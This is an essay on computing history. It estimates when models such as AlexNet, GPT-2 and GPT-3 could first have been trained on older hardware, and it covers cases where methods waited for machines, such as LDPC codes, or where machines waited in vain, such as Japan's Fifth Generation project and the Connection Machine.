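*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), a blog post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, objects to the word "lottery". Millidge argues that brains and artificial networks use the same basic principles of learning, and that hardware determines only the form they take. GPUs are good at multiplying large, full tables of numbers, so artificial networks are densely connected. A brain has to run on 10 to 20 watts, so its connections are sparse and seldom fire. On this view, some version of neural networks would have won on any sufficiently powerful hardware. Millidge admits to stating the case more strongly than he believes it, and similarities between brains and networks are weak evidence that no other method could have done as well. Still, networks held the MNIST record in 2003 without GPUs,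 which is hard to explain if they succeeded only because they suited GPUs.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language technology, points out that researchers can also influence which hardware gets built. It recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to make them. Buck's career is a small example. He had to run a neural network through a drawing program, and later designed the tool that made this unnecessary. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing AI hardware and software together, adds that a hardware lottery can speed up research by concentrating effort on whatever already runs well, citing AlexNet. The same concentration may now be holding back alternatives to the networks that run well on today's chips.

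### How long did the machines wait?

From 1986 until the early 2000s, computers were too slow for neural networks to succeed. A university's computers in the 1990s could not feasibly have trained either the best digit reader of 2010 or AlexNet. They fell short by factors of hundreds or thousands, and known improvements in method, such as rectified linear units, would have closed only part of that gap. Programmable GPUs were common between 2002 and 2006, but they were little used for training because they were not yet much better at it than ordinary processors. Judging by the results of people who tried, a skilled team could train networks on a GPU only about one and a half times as fast as on a well-programmed processor.

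Cards that could run CUDA programs went on sale in late 2006, and one with half the speed of a GTX 280 would have trained Cireşan's best network in about ten days. The distorted images, the training method and the benchmark were all at least three years old by then. The digit result came in March 2010, about three years after suitable hardware went on sale. For photographs, the lag is counted from the release of ImageNet in 2009, so it was also about three years at most. It may have been shorter, because the cards on sale in 2009 may not have had enough memory for AlexNet.

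Three years is a short lag compared with about two decades in chess, and it is a small part of the 26 years from 1986 to 2012. But the available hardware was very cheap. A GTX 580 cost about $500 at launch, and AlexNet's creators published their code, so any laboratory that doubted the result could buy two gaming cards and reproduce it within a week.

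## What is the earliest year in which a modern neural network could have been trained?

On speed alone, a computer that existed in 1997 could have trained AlexNet, fifteen years before the network was actually trained. The world's fastest computer in June 1997 was ASCI Red, a US Department of Energy machine that filled 104 cabinets. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* gives its speed as 1.07 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The two gaming cards that trained AlexNet had a combined peak speed of about 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, roughly three times as high.

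Dividing a network's training compute by the speed of old machines gives an earliest possible date for training it. That date can shift by a decade depending on which machine is used and which factors the calculation leaves out.

### How much compute did AlexNet take?

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives this formula:

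training compute = operations in a forward pass × 3 × passes through the data × number of examples

A forward pass is one calculation of the network's answer. Working out the adjustments by backpropagation takes about twice as much again, hence the 3. AlexNet's layers need about 724 million multiplications for one photograph and about as many additions, or 1.45 × 10⁹ FLOP. Its developers went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, so the total is

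1.45 × 10⁹ × 3 × 90 × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

AlexNet's training time provides a check on the estimate of 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) lists the GTX 580's peak speed as 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At that speed, two cards would perform 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in five and a half days, so AlexNet used about a third of their theoretical maximum. That is plausible, because no program keeps every part of a chip busy. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which estimates training compute for more than a hundred systems, allows for an error of a factor of two either way, so the estimate is precise enough.

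ASCI Red would have needed 5.4 days for this training run at its measured speed. TOP500 measures speed with Linpack, a program that solves a huge set of linear equations and keeps processors unusually busy, so training would have run more slowly. At a quarter of the Linpack speed, which is only a guess, it would have taken about three weeks.

### Language models on the fastest machines

GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) are OpenAI language models. Both are transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Training a transformer takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, multiplies the model's 174.6 billion weights by 300 billion training tokens and by six to get a training total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

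The figure for GPT-2 is less certain, because OpenAI did not publish it. The blogger dynomight lists four estimates, from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and settles on 10²¹. The lowest assumes that GPT-2 was trained on its text only once. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) puts that text at 28 billion tokens. With 1.5 billion weights, one pass would take a similar 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The highest estimate is probably too high. According to a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. Each has a peak speed of roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so all 32 could have performed at most 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. A total of 10²¹ would mean they ran at a bit over 40% of their peak, which is reasonable.

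The table shows these three totals divided by the Linpack speeds of machines that each led the ranking. The speeds come from TOP500, except those for BlueGene/L in 2007 and TaihuLight, which come from *Fastest supercomputer by year*.

| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | AlexNet (5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP) | GPT-2 (10²¹ FLOP) | GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-PACS, 1996 | 3.7 × 10¹¹ | 16 days | 86 years | 27,000 years |
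| ASCI Red, 1997 | 1.07 × 10¹² | 5.4 days | 30 years | 9,300 years |
| Earth Simulator, 2002 | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 4 hours | 323 days | 280 years |
| BlueGene/L, 2004 | 7.1 × 10¹³ | 2 hours | 164 days | 140 years |
| BlueGene/L, 2007 | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | under an hour | 24 days | 21 years |
| Roadrunner, 2008 | 1.03 × 10¹⁵ | under an hour | 11 days | 10 years |
| Titan, 2012 | 1.76 × 10¹⁶ | under an hour | 16 hours | 207 days |
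| TaihuLight, 2016 | 9.3 × 10¹⁶ | under an hour | 3 hours | 39 days |
| Summit, 2018 | 1.22 × 10¹⁷ | under an hour | 2 hours | 30 days |

If the owner of a machine gives it up for three months at most, and training runs at a quarter of the Linpack speed, only runs of about 22 days or less in the table qualify. AlexNet then becomes possible in 1996 and GPT-2 in 2008. GPT-3 becomes possible only with Japan's Fugaku in 2020, the year OpenAI published it. The lag is sixteen years for AlexNet, eleven for GPT-2 and zero for GPT-3. Much of this narrowing comes from higher spending. AlexNet ran on about $1,000 worth of gaming cards, and Karpathy puts the cost of GPT-2 at $43,000, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that was itself a kind of supercomputer.

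The date for GPT-3 is also too late, because Linpack requires 64-bit numbers, which training doesn't need. AlexNet used 32-bit numbers, which a GTX 580 processes eight times as fast as 64-bit ones. Summit's chips have special circuits for multiplying 16-bit numbers, so Summit could probably have trained GPT-3 within a few weeks in 2018.

Someone willing to build a dedicated machine could have started even earlier. A GTX 580 graphics card performs about 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in three months at the one-third utilization AlexNet achieved. Training GPT-3 in that time would have taken about 77,000 cards. At Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of around $300 each, the cards would have cost $23 million, not including the computers, network and electricity. A large technology company could have afforded that in 2012.

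All these dates assume the original training methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that by 2019, researchers could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the compute. The factor would be 30 if AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes through the data, when it had nearly reached its final accuracy. With the 44-fold saving, the fastest machine of June 1993, a CM-5 at Los Alamos, would have needed nine days to reach AlexNet's accuracy, running at a quarter of its Linpack speed.

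Matching GPT-2 now takes about one twenty-third of the original computation. In January 2026 a run of Karpathy's nanochat program slightly beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests using 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, according to the project's guide on the documentation site Mintlify. The run took three hours on eight H100 chips. The Earth Simulator could have done that much computation in eight weeks at a quarter of its speed, which moves the earliest possible year for GPT-2 from 2008 to 2002.

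Even a small language model would have been hard to train in the 1990s. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes re-creating the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, by training it on 10 billion tokens of text. That takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A 256-processor Cray T3E, which ranked 22nd in the world in June 1997, reached 112 billion FLOP/s on TOP500's benchmark. The training would have taken two years at that speed, or eight years at a quarter of it.

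### What could a university laboratory have afforded?

CP-PACS, the 1996 machine in the table, belonged to the University of Tsukuba in Japan, so one university did own a computer fast enough for AlexNet. But its builders had been planning it for computational physics since 1991, and they would have been unlikely to give it up for nine weeks to train an image classifier.

It is fairer to compare what $1,000 would buy. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* takes Moore's law to mean an elevenfold gain in seven years. If that rate held for the Toronto group's cards, which went on sale in late 2010, a laboratory could have spent the same money in 2003 on hardware an eleventh as fast and trained AlexNet in two months.

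Real hardware improved less evenly, and the GPUs of 2005 had little advantage over ordinary processors. The CUDA cards of late 2006 were probably the first cheap hardware that could have trained the network. Two of them might have taken about a month, but each had only a quarter of the GTX 580's memory, so the laboratory would have had to buy more cards or process fewer photographs at once. The earliest date therefore moves from 1996 to about 2007.

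Better methods would have helped such a laboratory more than the owner of a supercomputer, because they could have removed the need for a GPU. With the 44-fold saving, reaching AlexNet's accuracy would have taken about twelve days on one 2011 processor instead of a year and a half. On a late-1990s PC, which was about twenty times slower, it would have taken eight months, and by about 2003 it would have taken three.

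Training GPT-2 in 2012 would have required about 250 GTX 580 graphics cards for three months, or $75,000 worth of cards. With the methods of 2026, eleven cards would have been enough, if programmers could have fit the work into each card's 3 gigabytes of memory.

### Memory, communication and failed experiments

ASCI Red had 1,212 gigabytes of memory, two hundred times as much as the two graphics cards used to train AlexNet. But that memory was spread over 7,264 nodes (small computers linked by a network), or about 170 megabytes per node. AlexNet's weights alone take up 240 megabytes, so programmers would have had to divide AlexNet among several nodes.

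The nodes also have to exchange results. AlexNet's training program adjusted the weights after every 128 photographs, or about 840,000 times. To finish in 5.4 days, ASCI Red would have had to combine corrections from thousands of nodes nearly twice a second. With 57 nodes for every photograph in a batch, many would have spent most of their time waiting, and a smaller part of the machine might have trained the network almost as fast.

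Communication is less of an obstacle for large networks, which give each processor more to do between exchanges. Erdil and Besiroglu simulated communication delays to find the largest training run possible on GTX 580s. Under ideal conditions, 16 million cards could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in three months while staying above 80% of peak utilization, enough to train a model as big as GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023. The cards would have cost about $5 billion. Some of the delays in the simulation are guesses, and it ignores card failures, which would be frequent with 16 million cards.

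The training compute estimates cover only the final, successful run. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* notes that developers often train a system several times to choose settings such as the number of layers, and that papers often don't report these runs. If AlexNet's developers had needed fifty full-sized attempts, these would have taken ASCI Red nine months at its Linpack speed, or three years at a quarter of that speed. Its owners would have had to commit that time without knowing whether the idea would work.

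### Training data and a reason to try

Nobody could have trained AlexNet on ASCI Red in 1997 in any case, because ImageNet, which VentureBeat dates to 2006, did not exist yet.

It is less clear whether enough text was available. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and a reader of dynomight's post doubted that anyone could have collected as much in 2005. Enough writing certainly existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a language model trained only on English text from before 1931. Willison gives its training set as 260 billion tokens, about nine times the estimate for GPT-2's. But in 2005 most of that text was still on paper, and somebody would have had to scan it.

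In a blog post, dynomight mainly asks why nobody trained GPT-2 on BlueGene/L, which by November 2005 could have done it in 41 days at full speed. Part of the explanation is that the machine cost $290 million and belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory, and that transformers and several other necessary techniques didn't exist. Dynomight considers this incomplete because it doesn't explain why nobody had invented the techniques or built such a machine for language. Dynomight argues that cheap compute led to small experiments, whose results attracted people and money for larger ones. In 2000 no one knew how good a language model could become, or what it would cost to find out.

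Dynomight imagines a civilisation that has rebuilt the technology of 2005 and remembers only that 10²¹ FLOP of training on text produces something useful. Dynomight thinks this civilisation would probably succeed sooner than we did. This seems right, since most of the risk in spending $290 million would be gone. But the survivors would still have to work out the method by trial and error, and each full-sized attempt would take months.

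### Karpathy's return to 1989

Karpathy's re-creation of LeCun's 1989 postcode reader is a small-scale test of how much later knowledge would have helped. The original network had 9,760 weights. It trained for three days on a Sun workstation, using 7,291 images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels, and misread 5.0% of the 2,007 test images. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. His network trained in 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times faster, and had an error rate of 4.09%.

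Karpathy then added later techniques one after another, keeping the ones before.

| Technique added | Passes through the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 4.09% |
| A measure of error designed for choosing between categories | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, which sets the size of the adjustment separately for each weight | 23 | 3.59% |
| Shifting the images by up to a pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 1.59% |

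Thirty-three years of research removed about 60% of the errors without making the network slower to use. Training took almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly twelve days in 1989. Using 50,000 training images instead of 7,291 also reduced the error rate, to 2.74% with the original method and 1.25% with the improved one. Labelling the extra digits would have cost money. The original method also went through the larger set 100 times, which is thirty times as much training and would have taken three months on the Sun workstation.

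Several later inventions did not help. Karpathy tried a tiny transformer for images with about the same number of weights, and it did worse than LeCun's convolutional design. Other techniques, such as extra connections that skip over layers, mainly keep the training of very large networks stable, so they are of little use in one this small. Their benefit depends on scale, as does that of better pruning in chess. Karpathy concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to improve the network further.

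Even the 60% is somewhat inflated, because Karpathy compared techniques by their results on the test images, which tends to favour techniques that happen to suit those images. He also benefited from trials that took a minute or two. In 1989, a hundred trials of three days each would have taken one workstation ten months.

### Transformers on vintage computers

In 2026 several hobbyists put transformers on much older machines. *ATTN/11*, by dbrll, describes a transformer for the PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. It has one layer and 1,216 weights, and it learns to reverse a sequence of eight digits. The project follows an earlier program that taught a network the XOR function (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) on machines from 1965 and 1970.

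Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) describes a transformer that fit into 32 kilobytes of memory because its developer used whole-number arithmetic instead of floating point and looked up difficult functions in tables. Hand-tuned settings cut the training time from hours or days to about five minutes. On a PDP-11/44 with a 6 MHz processor, the network reversed every sequence correctly after about 350 training steps, or three and a half minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11*.

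hammer32, in *MacMind*, trained a transformer of the same size on a 1989 Macintosh. The program is written in HyperTalk, a scripting language that Apple released in 1987, and it learns a fixed rearrangement of positions used in signal processing.

These projects show that a computer of the 1970s could carry out every step of training a transformer. In that narrow sense, a modern neural network could have been trained before 1980. But a programmer of the time could have reversed eight digits with a few lines of code, and GPT-2 has over a million times as many weights. The hobbyists also knew in advance that transformers work, which helped them greatly when tuning the settings. A researcher who had thought of the design in 1979 would have seen a slow way to do a trivial task, and would have had no evidence that the same design could ever write an essay.

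A transformer can generate text on the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. It has 25,000 weights, fits on a floppy disk and takes about a minute per token, according to adunk's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*. Training on a token takes about three times as much calculation as generating one, so at the same speed of calculation, training on even a million tokens would take nearly six years.

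The resulting sentences are broken, as the developer expected. A commenter on adunk's *Soul Player C64* (2026) suspected that a simple table of which words tend to follow which others would predict text better. Claude Shannon had described that method in 1948, and a Commodore could have built such a table from a short text in an afternoon.

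## When did good methods wait for machines, or machines wait in vain?

Around 1960 Robert Gallager, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), invented low-density parity-check codes, a way of correcting errors in transmitted data. The electronics of the time were much too slow to decode them, and satellite television adopted them only in 2005. This is the reverse of chess, where the hardware was ready before the method. Governments and companies have also built hardware for a method that never made much use of it.

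### Decoding by many small checks

Noise on a telephone line or radio link turns some 1s into 0s and vice versa. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate for reliable communication, and that a long code chosen at random can come close to it. Such a code is hard to decode, because a receiver that compares the signal with every possible message of 100 bits has to make about 10³⁰ comparisons.

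Gallager's codes replace this search with many small checks. Take a message of three bits, a, b and c, and add three more, d, e and f, so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

(a, b, d), (b, c, e) and (a, c, f)

The message 101 becomes 101110. If noise flips the first bit, the receiver gets 001110. The first and third groups now have an odd number of 1s, and the second still has an even number. Only the first bit belongs to both groups with an odd count, so the receiver flips it back.

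Usually the receiver also knows how clearly each bit arrived. Suppose a was faint and has a 40% chance of being 1, while b is 90% likely to be 0 and d is 80% likely to be 1. For the group to be even, a must be 1 if exactly one of b and d is 1. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. If the third group also gives 74%, combining both with the original 40% raises the chance that a is 1 to 84%. The decoder then uses the better estimate of a to improve the estimates of its neighbours, and repeats this process, called iterative decoding, until all the checks come out even.

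"Low-density" means each check covers only a few bits, however long the code is. In a common design, each bit belongs to three checks and each check covers six bits. A code of 10,000 bits then has 30,000 links between bits and checks, and the decoder sends two numbers along each link in every round. Doubling the length of the code only doubles the work in each round.

### How much of the wait was due to hardware?

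In *Channel Coding*, a history of their field, Costello and Forney (2006) say nobody was interested in the codes in the 1960s and 1970s because the codes were far too complex for the available technology. They find it harder to explain why their colleagues went on ignoring the codes until the mid-1990s.

A rough calculation supports them. Fifty rounds of decoding on a 10,000-bit code involve 3 million numbers. At twenty instructions each, a 1-MIPS computer would need a minute to recover the 5,000 bits of the message. Modems built to the first international standard with error-correcting codes, from 1986, ran at 9,600 bits a second, so a general-purpose processor would have needed about 115 MIPS to keep up. Testing the idea required much less speed. A 1-MIPS machine would have taken about a day and a half to decode 10 million bits, enough to measure an error rate of one in 100,000. Researchers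 could buy workstations that fast by the mid-1980s, ten years before the revival.

Products could have used special chips for this kind of decoding. In 1981 Michael Tanner pointed out that it suits integrated circuits because it consists of many simple operations that can run in parallel, and he suggested that such codes might compete with the ones then in use. Researchers largely forgot that paper too. Slow hardware therefore explains roughly the first twenty years of the wait, and neglect explains most of the next fifteen.

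The neglect arose partly because most textbooks covered only algebraic codes, whose designers tried to make the most similar pair of valid messages as different as possible. This was the wrong goal for approaching Shannon's limit. The change came largely from outsiders. In 1993 Claude Berrou, a professor of circuit design, and two colleagues presented turbo codes, whose decoders also exchange estimates repeatedly. Many listeners assumed the group had made an error of 3 decibels, a factor of two in signal power, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year. The new code needed about 30% less power than NASA's standard code, with about the same decoding effort, so faster chips cannot explain the gain.

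Soon afterwards David MacKay and Daniel Spielman, who came from physics and computer science, independently rediscovered codes like Gallager's. Later designers included some bits in many more checks than others. In simulations, one of these codes came within 0.04 decibels of Shannon's limit, or about 1% in power. Costello and Forney note with some surprise that getting this close required no other extension of Gallager's codes. A standard for fast Ethernet had also adopted the codes by 2006. According to *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering* (2013), they were by then the most widely used way of correcting errors without asking the sender to repeat the data. Neural networks had a similar history, since the low opinion of backpropagation outlasted the slow computers that had caused it.

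### Did AI stall at one million instructions a second?

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) blames AI's slow progress on the decades its programs spent at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), while general computing power grew by his estimate a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990. After that, the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec credits this growth with a burst of progress in reading text, recognising speech and driving vehicles. In 1992, for example, a program called Sphinx II could understand any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits.

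Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, compared AI to early aircraft, which had needed strong engines more than refined wings, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly." He calculated that the brain was about a million times as powerful as a PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories at the time, and expected a million dollars to buy a computer as powerful as the brain within about ten years.

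John McCarthy, who led Stanford's AI laboratory and was Moravec's adviser, wrote a sceptical reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, and that existing ideas might fail even with a billion times the power. On Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 needed 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to process one picture fully. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If brute force could solve vision, somebody should have been able to show it working on a single picture. (McCarthy did allow that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.)

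This argument works well for a finished method, which a patient researcher can run slowly. It is weaker for a robot that has to steer. It is weaker still for a program that learns from examples, because at two days per picture, one pass through 7,000 pictures would take more than 35 years.

Chess is a test of Moravec's claim on the machines of the time. By hippke's measurements, a 1-MIPS computer running Stockfish 8 at three minutes a move would be rated about 2,200, which is master level. The first full chess program ran in 1958 on an IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS, and Moravec says it "played atrociously". Stockfish would have had to be much smaller to fit even into the PDP-10's memory of about 1.2 megabytes, but much better chess was possible at that speed. The same is true of planning software, where Gomory's cuts went unused for decades.

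Other successes of the 1990s fit Moravec's account better. In 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, and the same run at 1 MIPS would have taken almost five years. Speech recognition also needed speed, because it had to keep up with a speaker. Slow machines were a serious obstacle in both areas, although somebody might have found a more efficient method.

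The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whose computers Moravec thought determined progress in AI. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, a government could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the most powerful machine in the field, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had a large one. Hanson also objected that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because these fields seemed to need so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought depended on how much a program knows, where faster hardware might not have helped.

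Moravec answered the first objection with a small model. It assumes that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, that 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS machine, and that the cost of computing halves every year. Each researcher would then have enough power in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers costing $10 million a year each would have it in year 14, but Moravec doubted they would succeed, because ten people cannot do enough trial and error. This concedes much of Hanson's point, since it makes the date depend on the number of people searching as well as on the hardware. Hanson replied that if many researchers could work together without losing efficiency, it would be best to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

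It is also hard to say how much hardware is enough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes raising his estimate of the brain's computing power from a trillion operations a second in the 1970s to 100 trillion in the 1990s. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the higher estimate delays the date when machines match the brain by ten years. The 1998 paper expected cheap computers of the required power in the 2020s. AI systems with broad abilities arrived in that decade, although developers train them in data centres with far more computing power than Moravec's estimate for the brain.

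### The bitter lesson is about which methods win

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial, error and reward), argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. People easily confuse this claim with Moravec's. He says that adding knowledge helps in the short term and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search or learning. His main examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did much more calculation.

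None of this gives a date for the turning point. Statistical methods had won that competition more than a decade before Sphinx II. In Go, the switch to search came long after the switch in chess, partly because nobody had found a form of search that worked. In Sutton's account, the turning point came when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", so the date depends on which condition was met second.

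The lesson also doesn't specify how much computation the winning method needs. Deep Blue and Stockfish 8 both rely on search, but Stockfish can play at Kasparov's level while examining only a tiny fraction as many positions. Someone who fully accepted Sutton's argument in 1985 would have backed search, but still wouldn't have known whether Kasparov would lose in 1990 or in 2000.

The lesson is also hard to apply in advance. Logical inference is general and can use any amount of computation, so in 1982 it might have looked like the kind of method Sutton recommends.

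### Japan's inference machines

That year Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason from large stores of knowledge. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given "Ann is Bob's mother", "Bob is Carol's father" and a rule about grandmothers, the computer can infer that Ann is Carol's grandmother. The plan called for a machine that could make 100 million to a billion inferences a second, when a typical workstation made about 100,000.

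Ishikawa (1993) reports in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* that the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. The hardware met its target. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993) report in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* that it ran at 150 million inferences a second, about 1,500 times the speed of the 1982 workstation.

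But the applications, which included a program for legal reasoning, never got beyond demonstrations. The computer manufacturers that had supplied the engineers lost interest. Feigenbaum and Shrobe put this down to the lack of programs that customers found useful and to the use of a language outside the mainstream. In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a newspaper report from that week, which mentions as one lasting benefit that the project had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

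Special hardware was part of the problem. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, expected machines designed for logic to have a real advantage, but thought that general-purpose computers might improve enough to cancel it before the special machines were ready. Automated reasoning did advance quickly a few years later, through the clause-learning SAT solvers of the late 1990s, which ran on ordinary PCs.

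Japan's Fifth Generation project would probably not have produced much more if it had started with neural networks instead of logic in 1982, since affordable computers were still far too slow to train large networks when the project ended. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, argues that there was no alternative to logic in 1982, because neural networks were "a good seven years away". Treleaven also found the plan for Japan's next national computing project almost identical to the Fifth Generation plan, with neural networks in place of logic.

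### The Connection Machine

Thinking Machines Corporation, an American company, also developed its Connection Machine with AI in mind, building on Danny Hillis's doctoral research at MIT. The CM-2 model of 1987 had up to 65,536 simple processors, each working on one bit at a time, and could reach 2.5 billion FLOP/s. The company sold at least 70 machines across all models.

A few AI laboratories received small CM-2s with 4,096 processors. In the reply to Hanson, Moravec describes trying to run a robot-mapping program on one of them in 1992. Moravec arranged the work in half a dozen ways but never got more than about 40 MIPS, because the program repeatedly had to line up two grids of data and the processors were slow to communicate. Moravec's desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS, so two of those would have done the same job more cheaply. Other users had similar trouble, and the CM-2s in AI laboratories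 got very little use.

Neural networks suited the Connection Machine somewhat better. In 1987 Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg used one to train a network to pronounce written English, and the network ran nearly twice as fast as it did on a Cray-2 supercomputer. Again, communication limited speed more than calculation did.

Researchers could probably have got more out of the CM-2. Training LeCun's 1989 postcode reader took about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or three days on a workstation. A full-sized CM-2 running at only 1% of its top speed would have finished in about three quarters of an hour, so a group with regular access could have tried a hundred designs in three days. Few groups had such access, and a better postcode reader was a modest reward for learning to program such an unusual computer.

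The CM-2 was good at calculations that divide space into a regular grid, such as simulating stresses in a solid object. Its successor, the CM-5, was more flexible, but even the smallest cost a few million dollars, and Moravec knew of no AI project that could afford one. The National Security Agency bought a CM-5, and so did the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The company that made them had set out to build computers for AI, and with the methods of 2019, the Los Alamos machine could have matched AlexNet at classifying images, although it was built nineteen years earlier.

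### Why spare capacity lasted in some cases

Chess had a long lag because it used ordinary hardware. People kept buying faster PCs for office work and games, so the computing power available for chess kept growing whether or not anyone was improving chess programs. By contrast, nobody buys a faster inference machine unless inference is useful. Once customers lose interest, manufacturers stop improving the hardware, and ordinary computers overtake it before a better method arrives. *FGCS Digital Archive*, which preserves the Japanese project's software, warns that some of it does not run on current machines.

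Deadlines also matter. A chess program has three minutes for a move, and a planning program can run overnight, so a better method can make up for a slow computer. But a television receiver has to decode data as fast as it arrives, and a robot has to detect an obstacle in time to avoid it. In such tasks a good method may be useless until the hardware is fast enough, although researchers can test it earlier by running it slowly, as they could have done with Gallager's codes in the 1980s.

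These cases are not a fair sample. Historians write about Gallager's codes because the codes eventually worked. If researchers gave up on a hundred methods in the 1960s and only five proved useful on the computers of the 1990s, those five would get histories, and a reader could easily conclude that abandoned methods usually need only faster machines. Sutton's examples have the same weakness, since all four are fields where search or learning won. Expensive failures such as the Fifth Generation project also get histories, but cheap ones rarely do. A fairer count would start from a list made in advance, such as every method presented at one conference in 1970, and follow each to the present.

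The bias can also hide long lags, because nobody can measure a lag until somebody finds the method that ends it. If today's computers could already do some task with a method that nobody will discover until 2050, that case is missing from the record, though it would be one of the longest lags.

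## How much unused headroom do today's AI chips hold?

Researchers can't measure the headroom of today's chips until the methods that would use it exist, but they can measure how quickly methods have improved. A recent central estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the result of a three-year-old training run with about a two-hundredth of the compute. It is much less clear that someone with a few graphics cards has gained as much, because some of the best new methods help mainly on large machines.

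### Holding the result fixed

As in chess, the basic method is to choose a result and find the least compute that achieves it in each year. In an early example, the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* splits this saving into two parts. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network of 2019, needed half as much calculation as AlexNet for each pass through the photographs, and 1/22 as many passes.

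Such measurements are sensitive to small choices. At first, many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the same point in training, when the program suddenly cut the size of its adjustments to the weights. Reducing the adjustments gradually often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four but hardly changed the final accuracy.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted a formula to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known relationship between a model's size and its errors:

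L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the actual next word. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants. The second term is the error from having too few weights, and the third is the error from having too little text. Ho and colleagues then let each weight and token count for more in later years, and fitted the rate of increase to the published results. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the period.

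This calculation assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute on a small model as on a large one. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which α and β could change over time, which would make the saving depend on size. Those versions fitted the data nearly as well, so we can't tell from the historical record whether the saving depends on size.

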